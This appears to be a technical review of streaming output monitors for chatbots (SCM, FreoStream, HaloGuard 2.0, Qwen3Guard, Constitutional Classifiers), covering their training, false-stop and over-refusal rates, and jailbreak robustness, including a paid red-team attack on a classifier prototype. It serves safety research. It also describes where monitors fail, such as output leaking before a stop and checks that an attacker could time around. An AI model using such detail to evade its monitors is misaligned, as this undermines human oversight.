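|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 6.8% | 23.6% | 8.4% |
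| OKTest | 9.0% | 27.7% | 14.0% |
| OR-Bench | 8.0% | 36.0% | 8.0% |
| PHTest | 13.7% | 52.0% | 28.7% |

Many of these prompts resemble harmful ones. For example, a question about how meth damages the body produces activations close to those for harmful requests about the drug, so training that disrupts the harmful activations also disrupts those for the question. X-Boundary, Lu and colleagues' method, adds such borderline questions to the harmless set and a third term to the loss, which pushes the activations for refusals away from those for borderline questions. It did as well as circuit breakers in their main test of robustness.

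Circuit breakers look better when compared with more training on refusals. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), Llama-3-8B wrongly refused 16.5% of prompts with circuit breakers and 39.5% with ordinary refusal training. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern on three of their four collections, but on the fourth, OR-Bench, refusal training led to fewer false refusals than circuit breakers (22% against 36%).

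## The Streaming Content Monitor: stopping a harmful answer partway

An operator who can't retrain the writing model can still run a guard model beside it. Li and colleagues, in *From Judgment to Interference*, proposed the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), a guard trained to judge unfinished answers. It would be simpler to run an existing guard after every token and end the answer when the verdict is "unsafe", but they showed that this works very badly because existing guards are trained on finished answers.

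### Good on finished answers, bad on prefixes

They trained guards of three sizes on finished answers, then had them judge every prefix of the test answers. The table shows the share of harmless answers that each guard let through.

| Parameters | Guard, finished answers | Same guard, every prefix | SCM, every prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 96.8% | 87.6% | 96.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2% | 79.2% | 97.9% |
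| 7 billion | 93.3% | 63.2% | 97.7% |

On prefixes, the 7-billion-parameter guard caught 98.4% of harmful answers, compared with 97.2% for SCM, but it also stopped more than a third of the harmless ones. An answer about fraud may describe how a scam works before it explains how to avoid one, and a guard that judges the first half as a complete answer can mistake it for instructions. The guard also judges each answer hundreds of times as it is written, and any of those judgments can be wrong. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

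It probably also overstates the gap. The 7-billion-parameter guard was worse than the smaller ones even on finished answers, so something may have gone wrong in its training. The two larger guards did best at the most cautious setting Li and colleagues tried, which required ten alarms with a probability of at least 0.9. A still more cautious setting might have stopped fewer harmless answers.

Later evidence supports the basic finding. *SentGuard* ran ready-made guards after every sentence of answers that included the model's reasoning. Three of the guards had F1 scores of 92% to 95% on the finished texts, but wrongly flagged 45% to 59% of the safe answers at some point. GPT-5.5, with no training for the task, flagged 7% of the safe answers in that collection and 29% in another collection.

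### FineHarm: a label for every word

To train a monitor on prefixes, Li and colleagues wanted to know which parts of an answer were harmful. They began with about 43,600 answers, most of them from an existing safety collection called WildGuard and the rest from a Llama model without safety training. A language model split each answer into sentences and labelled each sentence harmful or harmless. They dropped answers whose sentence labels contradicted the label for the whole answer, leaving 29,082 answers, 12,837 of them harmful. In every harmful sentence, they then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and all other words as harmless. In the resulting dataset, FineHarm, about a third of the words in harmful answers are marked harmful.

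The rule is crude. In one FineHarm answer about breaking into an email account, it marks "email" and "address" as well as "victim" in the step "Find the victim's email address". It never marks words like "not" and "without", although they can reverse the meaning of an instruction. The labels also depend on how a sentence ends. The rule marks "best" and "way" in "The best way to steal a car", but the same words are harmless in "The best way to wash a car", so a monitor trained on these labels has to predict the rest of the sentence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can miss subtler kinds of harm.

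Monitors classified answers less accurately when trained on labels from two other methods of finding the harmful words than when trained on the rule's labels. One method marked the words to which a safety-trained model and an uncensored model gave very different probabilities, and the other had GPT-4o-mini delete words until the answer was harmless. This is a reason to prefer the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule marks the right words.

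The filtering step may matter more than the rule. The labelling model was told to mark sentences that were "harmful or sensitive", so the filter removed harmless answers with even one sensitive sentence because they contradicted their own labels. This is presumably why the number of harmless answers fell from 29,564 to 16,245. The removed answers are the kind that a monitor is most likely to stop by mistake, and the test set lacks them too, so SCM's 97.7% probably overstates how well it performs.

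### A loss with three parts

SCM is a Qwen2.5 language model with two scorers in place of its usual output layer. The token scorer gives each token a probability of harm, based on the question and the answer up to that token. The answer scorer reads only the last token and gives a probability for the whole answer. Training minimises

loss = α × L_token + (1 − α) × L_answer + β × L_logic

The first two parts penalise wrong probabilities for tokens and for whole answers. The third part ties the scorers together. If the answer is harmful, at least one of its tokens should be harmful. With a as the answer scorer's probability and m as the highest probability that the token scorer gives to any token,

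L_logic = −log(1 − a + a × m)

Suppose a is 0.9, so the answer looks harmful, but the highest token score is only 0.2. The expression in brackets is 0.28 and the penalty is 1.27. If one token scores 0.9, the penalty drops to 0.09. The token scorer has no access to later text, so this term trains it to find signs of harm in the text so far.

Li and colleagues also want the reverse to hold, with no harmful tokens in a harmless answer, but their formula hardly enforces this. If a is 0.1 and m is 0.9, the penalty is only 0.01. The experiments fit that reading. Adding the logic term to the 7-billion-parameter monitor cut missed harm from 7.6% to 2.8% and raised false stops from 0.7% to 2.3%. (With 1.5 billion parameters, both errors fell.)

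Once training is over, the answer scorer has no further use, and the operator runs only the token scorer.

### Stopping at the k-th flag

SCM flags a token when its score reaches a threshold θ, and stops the answer at the k-th flag. Li and colleagues chose k = 4 for all three sizes, with θ = 0.7 for the largest. Here is how the rule would work on a short phrase, with invented scores:

| Token | some | steps | to | hack | into | a | private | email |
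|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Flags so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The answer ends at "email". With k = 1 it would have ended at "steps", and so would an answer that went on to give steps for protecting an email account.

Raising k increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues suggest a small k for a children's service and a larger one for customer support, where needless stops annoy people. However, 44% of the answers in FineHarm are harmful. If only 1% were, about seven in ten of the largest SCM's stops at its chosen setting would be mistakes.

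The flags also never expire, which is a problem for long answers. If a monitor wrongly flags one token in 1,000 and the mistakes are independent, a harmless answer of 300 tokens has a 0.03% chance of reaching four flags. At 3,000 tokens the chance is 35%. FineHarm's harmless answers average only 216 words, so this problem would hardly show up in the tests. Requiring consecutive flags, as some other monitors do, avoids the build-up.

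### What the user has read by then

On average, SCM detected harm after 18% of the answer. It caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% and over 80% within the first 30%.

The harmful answers in FineHarm average 416 words in 21 sentences. At that length, 18% of an answer is about 75 words, or four sentences, and 30% is about 125 words. Without a buffer, the user has already seen this text when the monitor stops the answer. The first four sentences of step-by-step instructions may be little more than an introduction, but those of a hateful speech are already hateful. With k = 4, the user also sees three flagged tokens before the monitor can act.

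These percentages count from the start of the answer, not from where the harm begins. One FineHarm answer sorts some numbers and writes a poem about the ocean before it explains how to break into an email account. A stop after 18% would come during the poem, but would count as a fast detection in the average.

SCM seems to stop answers before they become explicitly unsafe. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first explicitly unsafe token in 300 answers and compared its position with the point where each monitor stepped in. SCM and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard both tended to stop before the marked token. This helps when an answer would have turned harmful, but a monitor that stops before explicit harm appears will also stop some answers that would have stayed harmless. SCM also reads the question, which may be part of the reason it stops early (see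 the next section).

### Other data and other labels

SCM's F1 for harmful answers was 97% on FineHarm, but Fang and colleagues measured an average of 74.5% on three other collections. Part of the drop comes from the collections, whose makers disagree about what counts as harmful. Even the best guards that read the finished answers averaged only 78% there. Still, an operator should expect results closer to 74.5% than to 97%.

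Fang and colleagues also question whether a monitor needs word labels. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of a guard trained on finished answers into separate features. They picked the features, typically 32, that best distinguished unsafe texts from safe ones, and stopped an answer when the weighted sum of those features passed a threshold. This method reached an average F1 of 84.3% across three collections, but nearly all of its lead over SCM comes from one of them. On the other two, both methods average about 82%.

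Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, object that FineHarm's answers don't come from the model the monitor will protect. Their monitor is a small module that reads the writing model's activations. It did slightly worse when they trained it on other models' answers, and the drop was larger when the other model came from a different family.

Their training needs only one label per answer. The scores of the last ten tokens must match that label, the first ten tokens must score as harmless, and the loss penalises sudden jumps and any fall in the harm score. Without these rules, the module had an F1 of 0.84 on WildGuard prompts when only its final verdict counted, but 0.51 when any flagged token stopped the answer. With them, the figures were 0.85 and 0.83. This is cleaner evidence for the gap than SCM's comparison, because only the training changed, with the same module and data.

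Another approach trains the monitor on what could come next. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, point out that copying a harmful answer's label to all its tokens would mark openings such as "I" and "The" as unsafe. They instead had four models write four continuations each from a prefix, scored all 16 with a guard model, and trained their monitor to predict the average score. The monitor is therefore a value function that predicts harm instead of reward. It gives an innocent opening a low score even if the answer in the data later turned harmful, and it gives "To build a bomb, first you must" a high score before any instruction appears.

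Kavumba and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter monitor on 813 harmful answers. It acted by the end of the first unsafe sentence in 92.6% of cases, compared with 89.9% for Qwen3Guard's streaming version. The two monitors wrongly stopped about the same share of harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, 4.5% and 4.6%. When Kavumba and colleagues used the worst continuation as the target instead of the average, timely stops rose to 95.1% and false stops to 6.8%. The first sentence was already unsafe in 91% of the harmful answers, so the test provides little evidence about harm that comes late.

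### FreoStream: a second opinion before the stop

Kavumba and colleagues' method looks ahead only during training. *FreoStream* (June 2026) looks ahead while the model writes its answer. A small streaming guard, Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, checks every token. If it flags one, a second copy of the guard with extra trained weights writes a short summary of what will probably come next, reasons about the text as a whole and gives its own verdict. FreoStream stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

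The training examples came from answers that a larger guard had flagged, only some of them correctly. GPT-4o read each answer up to the flag and predicted the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared these predictions with the real continuations, and the poor ones were discarded. GPT-4o was then shown the correct verdict and wrote the reasoning.

The tests used answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to harmless but sensitive questions and to four kinds of jailbreak:

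| | False stops, GPT-4o | False stops, DeepSeek-R1 | Successful jailbreaks, GPT-4o | Successful jailbreaks, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 28.37% | 19.38% | 17.18% | 8.60% |
| FreoStream | 7.20% | 9.37% | 12.51% | 6.35% |
| FreoStream without the second opinion | 28.71% | 20.87% | 12.03% | 6.46% |

The second opinion accounts for the entire reduction in false stops. It can only overrule an alarm, so it can't catch harm that the first guard misses, but it rarely overruled a correct alarm.

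The improvement against jailbreaks comes from further training of the first guard. FreoStream computes one training gradient (the direction in which to adjust the guard's parameters) from ordinary token labels and another from the reasoning examples. It then adds to the first gradient only the part of the second that lies along it, so the reasoning examples change the size of each training step but add no new direction. Extra training on token labels alone might have worked as well.

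FreoStream keeps two small models in memory, and each second opinion can run to 1,024 tokens. The total time was close to the original guard's because the protected model keeps writing during the second opinion, but this also delays justified stops. If the second opinion takes 200 tokens and the guard writes four times as fast as the protected model, the protected model writes another 50 tokens before the verdict. The operator has to hold those tokens in a buffer or let the user read them. The jailbreak figures count blocked answers, so they don't show how much text was released before the block.

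## Does the monitor read the answer or only the question? HaloGuard 2.0 and partial generation

SCM and FreoStream read the user's prompt along with the answer, which helps because the meaning of an answer can depend on the question. "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmless after a question about soup but alarming after one about explosives. However, a monitor that sees the prompt can also base its verdict on the prompt alone. In a test, such a monitor would appear to predict harm because it would stop harmful answers very early, but it would stop harmless answers to the same prompts just as early. An operator could get the same result with less computation by rejecting those prompts before the model writes anything.

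### The same prompts, seven models

How often a prompt filter blocks exchanges unnecessarily depends on how often suspicious prompts lead to harmful answers. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the same 6,000 prompts. The prompts came from four public collections, which labelled 53% of them malicious. Another language model then judged whether each answer complied with a malicious intent. Its judgements matched one human annotator's on 95% of a sample of 1,050 answers, and the other's on 93%.

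Only 3.66% of the 41,944 answers were harmful. The prompt's label matched the answer's label in 50.46% of cases. By these figures, a filter that rejected every malicious prompt would have blocked about 22,200 answers to prevent about 1,500 harmful ones.

The prompt also doesn't show which models will give a harmful answer. At least one of the seven models did so for 509 of the prompts, exactly one did for 159, and all seven did for only 18. A prompt filter that has to work for every model must reject all 509. A monitor that lets the model start writing can base its decision on that model's answer, although some harmful text may get out before it acts.

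The 50.46% figure makes prompt labels look worse than they are, because "malicious" has two meanings in this data. Only 520 of the 3,178 malicious prompts come from AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. The other 2,658 are labeled as prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a model ignore its developer's instructions, whether or not the aim is dangerous. Even if every answer to the AdvBench prompts was safe, safe answers to injection prompts would still account for more than four fifths of the disagreement.

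Mishra and colleagues also count refusals as safe answers. A user who would have received a refusal loses little if a filter blocks the prompt first, so the roughly 20,000 safe answers to malicious prompts don't all represent lost help. The case for letting the model start answering is still sound, but this experiment doesn't measure how much users would gain.

### How much of the answer a classifier needs

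Mishra and colleagues then trained five existing classifiers on finished answers and tested them on 6,998 new ones. They measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. AUPRC suits rare events better than AUC does. A perfect classifier scores 1, and a classifier that guesses at random scores the share of harmful answers, which was 0.036 here.

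| Classifier | Prompt only | Prompt and full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 |

Llama Guard, the best of the five classifiers, caught 87.6% of the harmful answers, and three quarters of its alarms were correct. Given only the first 30% of each answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their AUPRC on complete answers. For four of them, most of the gain from reading the answer came within its first 10%.

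For the four weaker classifiers, the prompt explains much of this. They reach 55% to 72% of their final score before the answer begins, so getting to 85% is less of a feat than it sounds. Llama Guard is the better evidence for early detection. It gets almost nothing from the prompt but scores about 0.78 after 30% of the answer, so nearly all of that must come from the answer's opening. (All five classifiers learned from prompts with answers. One trained on prompts alone might get more out of them.)

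A live monitor can't be set to check at 30% of an answer, because the answer's final length isn't known until it ends. It also needs different thresholds at different points. At the threshold that worked best on full answers, Llama Guard flagged almost everything when it had only the prompt. Mishra and colleagues tested fixed portions of finished answers, not a monitor that checks repeatedly and stops the text, so they didn't measure how often such a monitor would wrongly stop an answer. They also point out that an attacker who knew when the checks happen could delay the harmful part until after one of them.

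### A guard that had learned to judge the prompt

A monitor can come to rely on the prompt rather than the answer, as happened with the first version of HaloGuard 2.0, a guard model from the company Astroware. The model has 0.8 billion parameters and, after every token, gives the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. In their technical report, Lenin and colleagues say the first version scored respectably on benchmarks but had hardly learned to read answers.

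The cause was the training data. Of the 144,721 unsafe answers in the first training set, 97.8% were harmful from the first token. They came from models with weakened safety training, which tend to comply immediately. Training therefore taught the guard to flag nearly every unsafe answer at its first token, when the prompt is almost the only evidence.

Lenin and colleagues exposed the problem with a matched-pair test. They generated two answers to each of 332 prompts, one that turned harmful partway through and one that stayed safe, so the guard could tell them apart only by the text of the answers. The guard stopped the harmful answer and let the safe one finish in 13.9% of the pairs. It stopped both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%.

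The guard treated the safe and harmful answers alike in 86% of the pairs, and on the harmful ones its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. Both results suggest that it was judging mainly the prompt. Ordinary benchmarks showed similar signs, with more than a third of a later version's false stops coming within the first three tokens. Lenin and colleagues take the fact that the guard never stopped only the safe answer as proof that it was judging the prompt, but a perfect guard would never make that mistake either. The guard stopped only the harmful answer in 13.9% of the pairs, which, with no reversals, suggests that the answers had a small effect on its decisions.

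In an early experiment, Lenin and colleagues added safe answers to the training data by relabelling 19,033 borderline ones, without adding unsafe answers to match. This halved the false-stop rate but cut recall by 17 points, because the guard still classified answers by their subject and began to treat whole topics as safe.

### Two answers to every prompt

The remedy that worked was a second training set of 106,043 answers, about half of them unsafe. Each safe answer is paired with an unsafe answer to the same prompt, with similar vocabulary and length. The monitor can't predict the label from the prompt alone, because each prompt appears equally often with safe and unsafe answers.

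The same model also has to write both twins. With an earlier set, whose twins came from different models, accuracy on matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but the average F1 on six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The guard had probably learned to recognise each model's writing style, which is another way to get the right verdict without judging the content.

About half of the unsafe answers in the new set start harmlessly, for example with a caveat or a refusal, before they turn harmful. Lenin and colleagues generated the two parts separately and joined them, so they know the onset exactly. All tokens before the onset count as safe and all later ones as unsafe. Training then minimises a weighted average of the errors:

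loss = Σ w_t × error_t / Σ w_t

In the second round of training, the weight w_t is 3 for tokens within 16 positions of the onset and 1 for all others. In a 300-token answer with the onset in the middle, this raises the 33 tokens around the onset from 11% to 27% of the total weight, so the guard learns more from the place where its verdict should change.

A copy of the first guard trained on the new set became better at reading answers but worse on the benchmarks. In an early round it had an average F1 of 69.1, compared with 72.8 for the first guard. Lenin and colleagues found that its scores had moved closer together, so no single threshold separated safe from unsafe answers as well as before. They then averaged the two guards, parameter by parameter:

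released guard = ½ × first guard + ½ × retrained guard

The two guards can be averaged because the second started as a copy of the first. The average kept much of the correction and did far better on the benchmarks than either parent, but it lost some of the ability to detect harm that starts partway through an answer. In another early round, the equal average detected 47.6% of such onsets with an F1 of 81.0, while the retrained guard alone detected 72.6% with an F1 of 76.3. An operator who is mainly worried about answers that turn harmful late might prefer the retrained guard despite its lower F1.

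### When HaloGuard stops an answer

The application stops the answer as soon as either of these conditions is met:

- one token has a probability of harm of at least 0.975
- two tokens in a row have a probability of at least 0.70

The first condition is for very short harmful answers, and the second is for text that drifts gradually into harm. Scores of 0.60, 0.72 and 0.74 would stop an answer because the two high scores are consecutive, while scores of 0.60, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.90 would not. Rules that wait for a long run of high scores do well on benchmarks, where most unsafe answers are long, but can't stop an answer of one or two words.

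On six benchmarks with 12,347 answers in total, the remedy raised the average F1 from 72.8 to 83.6. False stops fell by 38%, from 1,465 to 912. The best streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which has five times as many parameters, scored 81.0.

Lenin and colleagues chose the thresholds on these same benchmarks. This made little difference, since the F1 was still 83.3 when they chose them on one half of the data and tested on the other. A bigger concern is that they used the first guard's benchmark mistakes to decide what kinds of answers to put in the second training set. They kept the benchmark answers themselves out of the training data, but the guard was still trained on the kinds of cases that the benchmarks test. They also give no matched-pair result for the released guard, even though that test revealed the problem, so the better F1 is only indirect evidence that the guard now reads the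 answer.

On WildGuardTest, the false-stop rate fell from 14.1% to 4.9% after the remedy, as one would expect if the guard had stopped reacting to harmful-sounding prompts. But the share of harmful answers it missed rose slightly, from 28.7% to 30.1%. Some errors on these benchmarks are debatable. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors of an intermediate version and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the benchmarks and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some overlap.

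When the guard monitors 64 answers at once on one H100 graphics processor, it averages 0.37 milliseconds per token. It checks one token from each answer in a single step, however, so each answer waits 23.7 milliseconds for a verdict and gets about 42 verdicts per second. If a model wrote 50 tokens per second, the guard would be 3.7 seconds behind after 1,000 tokens unless it checked several tokens from each answer per step. Lenin and colleagues expect further optimisation to speed up the monitoring of single answers. They also recommend a short buffer where no harmful text may be released, since even a prompt alarm comes after the first harmful tokens.

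### Finding the onset by sampling

Constructed answers turn harmful at an exactly known point, but they may not resemble the answers models write on their own. Qwen3Guard's developers trained its streaming version on existing answers instead, so they had to find where each one turned harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a two-stage search for that point.

In the first stage, several language models continue the answer from every prefix, and a guard model classifies the results. A prefix is suspect if at least 85% of its continuations are unsafe or controversial, a threshold that agreed well with human judgement in early trials. This stage takes a lot of computation, because with ten continuations per prefix, a 300-token answer needs 3,000 continuations.

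Sampling alone would place many onsets too early. If someone asks for instructions to build a bomb and the answer begins "Sure, here", nearly all continuations may be harmful, although the text so far contains nothing dangerous. The label would then depend on the prompt, and a guard trained on it would learn the same shortcut as the first HaloGuard. In the second stage, a large language model therefore judges each suspect prefix without guessing what comes next. The first token at which both stages agree becomes the onset, and every token from there on gets the unsafe label.

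The forecasting monitor of Kavumba and colleagues also learns from sampled continuations, but without the second stage. A forecast can legitimately rely on the prompt, because a harmful request makes a harmful answer more likely, but how much more likely depends on the model. Their forecasts come from continuations by four Llama and Qwen models, and Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that a different model could respond to the same prompts quite differently.

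Qwen3Guard's developers tested the timing of its alarms on the same 813 answers that Kavumba and colleagues later used. People had marked the first unsafe sentence in each answer rather than the first unsafe token, on which annotators rarely agree. Qwen3Guard's first alarm fell within the marked sentence in almost 86% of cases. But the harm in these answers nearly always starts in the first sentence, so even a monitor that raised the alarm at the first word of every answer would score 91%.

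The tests in *FreoStream* give a better idea of whether Qwen3Guard reads the answer. On harmless answers to sensitive questions, the smallest streaming version had a false-stop rate of 28.4%, compared with 26.2% for a related guard of the same size that saw only the prompt. Against jailbreaks, which often disguise the request, the streaming guard missed only 17% of attacks, while the prompt-only guard missed 56%. The small streaming guard evidently uses the answer to find harm that the prompt hides, but not to clear a harmless answer when the prompt looks harmful. This weakness may be partly due to size, since the streaming version with 8 billion parameters had a false-stop rate of only 11.4%.

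The prompt could also explain why SCM and Qwen3Guard, like the first HaloGuard, tend to stop answers before the first explicitly unsafe token. Fang and colleagues observed this pattern but suspect that these monitors react to single keywords. A matched-pair test could help decide between the two explanations. A monitor that relies on the prompt would stop both answers in a pair at about the same early point, while one that reacts to keywords would stop each answer where a suspicious word appears.

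### What FineHarm can show about early detection

The same question applies to the claim that SCM detects harm after 18% of an answer on average. Li and colleagues published the number of answers of each kind in FineHarm:

| | Harmful answers | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 12,677 | 6,091 |
| Harmless prompt | 160 | 10,154 |

A rule that labels an answer harmful whenever its prompt is harmful would be right for 22,831 (12,677 + 10,154) of the 29,082 answers, or 78.5%. It would label each answer before the first token, so by the measure used for SCM it would detect harm after 0% of the answer.

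| | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers let through |
|---|---|---|
| Judging by the prompt alone | 98.8% | 62.5% |
| 7-billion-parameter guard trained on finished answers, run on every prefix | 98.4% | 63.2% |
| SCM with 7 billion parameters | 97.2% | 97.7% |

The first two rows are almost identical. This may be a coincidence, since smaller guards trained the same way let more harmless answers through. But it would also make sense for a guard that has to judge the first few words of an answer to rely on the prompt.

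SCM's final verdicts must depend on the answer. Even if all its false stops fell on harmless answers to harmful prompts, it would still let about 94% of those answers finish, and it couldn't tell from the prompt alone which answers are harmless.

That doesn't mean the monitor recognises harmful content early, because the first words of an answer often reveal whether the model is refusing. FineHarm takes most of its answers from WildGuard, and *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that WildGuard's data label all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts as harmless. A monitor can therefore seem to detect harm early when it has only detected that the model didn't refuse. The absence of a refusal is still a useful signal. If the prompt asks for a phishing email and the answer starts with "Subject:", stopping early is probably right. The signal fails when the model neither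 refuses nor does harm, for instance when it answers a question about phishing by explaining how to spot a phishing email.

Writing style may be another clue. Li and colleagues added 5,726 harmful answers from a single uncensored model before filtering the data, but no harmless answers from it. A monitor that learned to recognise that model's style would do well on FineHarm and worse elsewhere. HaloGuard's developers had the same problem when their paired answers came from different models.

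FineHarm also provides very little evidence about harmful answers to harmless prompts, although catching them is one of the main reasons to monitor answers at all. Only 160 of its 12,837 harmful answers are of this kind, and a tenth of the data went into the test set, so SCM's results include about 16 of them.

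## Constitutional Classifiers: stopping answers in a commercial product

Almost all of a commercial chatbot's answers are harmless, unlike those in FineHarm, so even if a monitor rarely stops a harmless answer, its false stops can outnumber its correct ones. Anthropic has run monitors on its commercial chatbot, Claude, since 2025. These monitors, called Constitutional Classifiers, can stop Claude in the middle of an answer. Anthropic first built them to keep Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

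### From written rules to two classifiers

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the model may and may not write about. For chemical weapons, the list in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) allows explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and adding known jailbreak techniques. The training set also includes harmless conversations from contractors. If Anthropic changes its mind about what counts as harmful, it can edit the list and generate new data.

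The first system, from January 2025, uses two classifiers trained on this data. The input classifier reads the prompt before Claude starts to answer, and it also looks for prompts designed to defeat the output classifier. The output classifier reads only the answer, so it can't take the shortcut that the first HaloGuard took. It gives a probability of harm after every token, and the software ends the stream when that probability passes a threshold.

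Each training answer has a single label, y, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. With p_t as the probability after t tokens, training minimises

loss = λ × L_text + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, which is −log p_t for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one. L_text is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which helps prevent overfitting.

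Early in training, p_t is the classifier's estimate at token t. Later it becomes the highest estimate so far, because the software can't undo a stop. Suppose the estimates for a harmless answer are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. Under the first definition, the loss at the third token is only 0.22, even though the user's answer would have ended at the second. Under the second definition, the loss is 1.61 at the third token and at least that at every later token. The classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable, so Sharma and colleagues move gradually from the first definition to the second.

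### Three versions and three refusal rates

Sharma and colleagues had people attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 participants and estimate that 183 were active and spent about 4,700 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Each participant tried to find one method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000. No method in the 113 reports got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. No participant got more than six answers with full detail.

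However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so nobody could have sold it. Sharma and colleagues then widened the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers. They report refusal rates for two sets of rules:

| Version | Rules cover | Refusals on Claude.ai | Test of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN weapons | about 44% | People attacking it directly |
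| Improved | CBRN weapons | about 1.74% | Prompts from the attacks on the prototype |
| Improved | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 5,681 automatically built jailbreaks |

The 0.38% that people usually quote is in the last row and amounts to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. In the same version, the classifiers cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to under 5% and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The best evidence of robustness and the best refusal rate therefore come from different systems.

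Most of the protection also came before Claude wrote anything. In a random tenth of the attack prompts, 14% succeeded against Claude's safety training alone, 2% when Sharma and colleagues added the input classifier, and 0.5% when they also added the output classifier. The output classifier removed three quarters of the remaining successes, but they don't report how well it worked without the input classifier.

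A fault in the software around the classifiers let it go on delivering up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had raised the alarm. Because of this delay, one report seemed at first to show that the prototype had been beaten completely, although the classifier's verdicts were right.

### Reading the question and the answer together

However, an output classifier that can't see the prompt misses harm that only the prompt reveals. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced both classifiers with one "exchange classifier". It judges the prompt first, then each batch of new answer tokens together with the prompt. Seeing the prompt makes the old shortcut possible again, and the paper reports no matched-pair test of whether the classifier uses it.

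The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced, because a larger model now had to process every answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one checked all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one, and only the larger one could trigger a refusal. A false alarm in the first stage now led to some extra computation instead of a lost answer, so the first stage could be oversensitive. It still accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it checked all the traffic.

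A probe can do the same screening almost for free. At each token, it joins the activations from all of Claude's layers into one long list, ψ_t, and computes

p(harmful | text up to token t) = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

W holds one learned weight per activation, and b is a constant. The sum in brackets is the logit, z_t, and the function σ turns it into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 50%, −4 becomes 1.8% and 4 becomes 98.2%.

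To show how little computation this takes, Cunningham and colleagues use the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They assume 46 layers with a width of 4,096 and get about 377,000 operations per token. The correct figures, from the model's configuration on Hugging Face, are 62 layers and a width of 5,376, which give 2 × 62 × 5,376, or about 667,000 operations. The conclusion still holds, since a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 12,000 times as many.

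### Smoothing over 16 tokens

A single odd token can produce a high logit in harmless text. During training, the probe is therefore scored on the average over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

If one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have −2, that token's logit alone would give a 99.97% probability of harm. The average over all 16 tokens is −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of 20%.

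Averaging delays detection slightly. If the text turns harmful and the logits jump from −4 to 4, the average doesn't rise above zero until the ninth harmful token. At 50 tokens per second, this delay is less than a fifth of a second. Cunningham and colleagues tried several window lengths and found that both much shorter and much longer ones let more attacks through. In live use, they replace the window with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

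### Two answers with the same opening

The labels cause a harder problem, because they apply to whole exchanges. Take two answers that begin with the same 100 harmless tokens. Answer A then turns harmful for 20 tokens, and answer B stays harmless. Ordinary training copies A's label to all of its tokens and B's label to all of its own. On the shared opening, the probe then has to minimise

−log p − log(1 − p)

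which is lowest at p = 0.5. The probe learns to give harmless text a 50% probability of harm. No amount of extra data helps if the openings are the same, because the labels contradict each other.

Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting the tokens:

loss = Σ_t w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

The weights add up to 1, and tokens with high logits get nearly all of it. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on those tokens, and they set it to 1. Suppose the probe already does what it should, with a smoothed logit of −4 on harmless text and 4 on harmful text:

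| Answer | Ordinary average loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| A: 100 harmless tokens, then 20 harmful ones | 3.35 | 0.02 |
| B: 120 harmless tokens | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B with a false alarm at one token | 0.05 | 3.86 |

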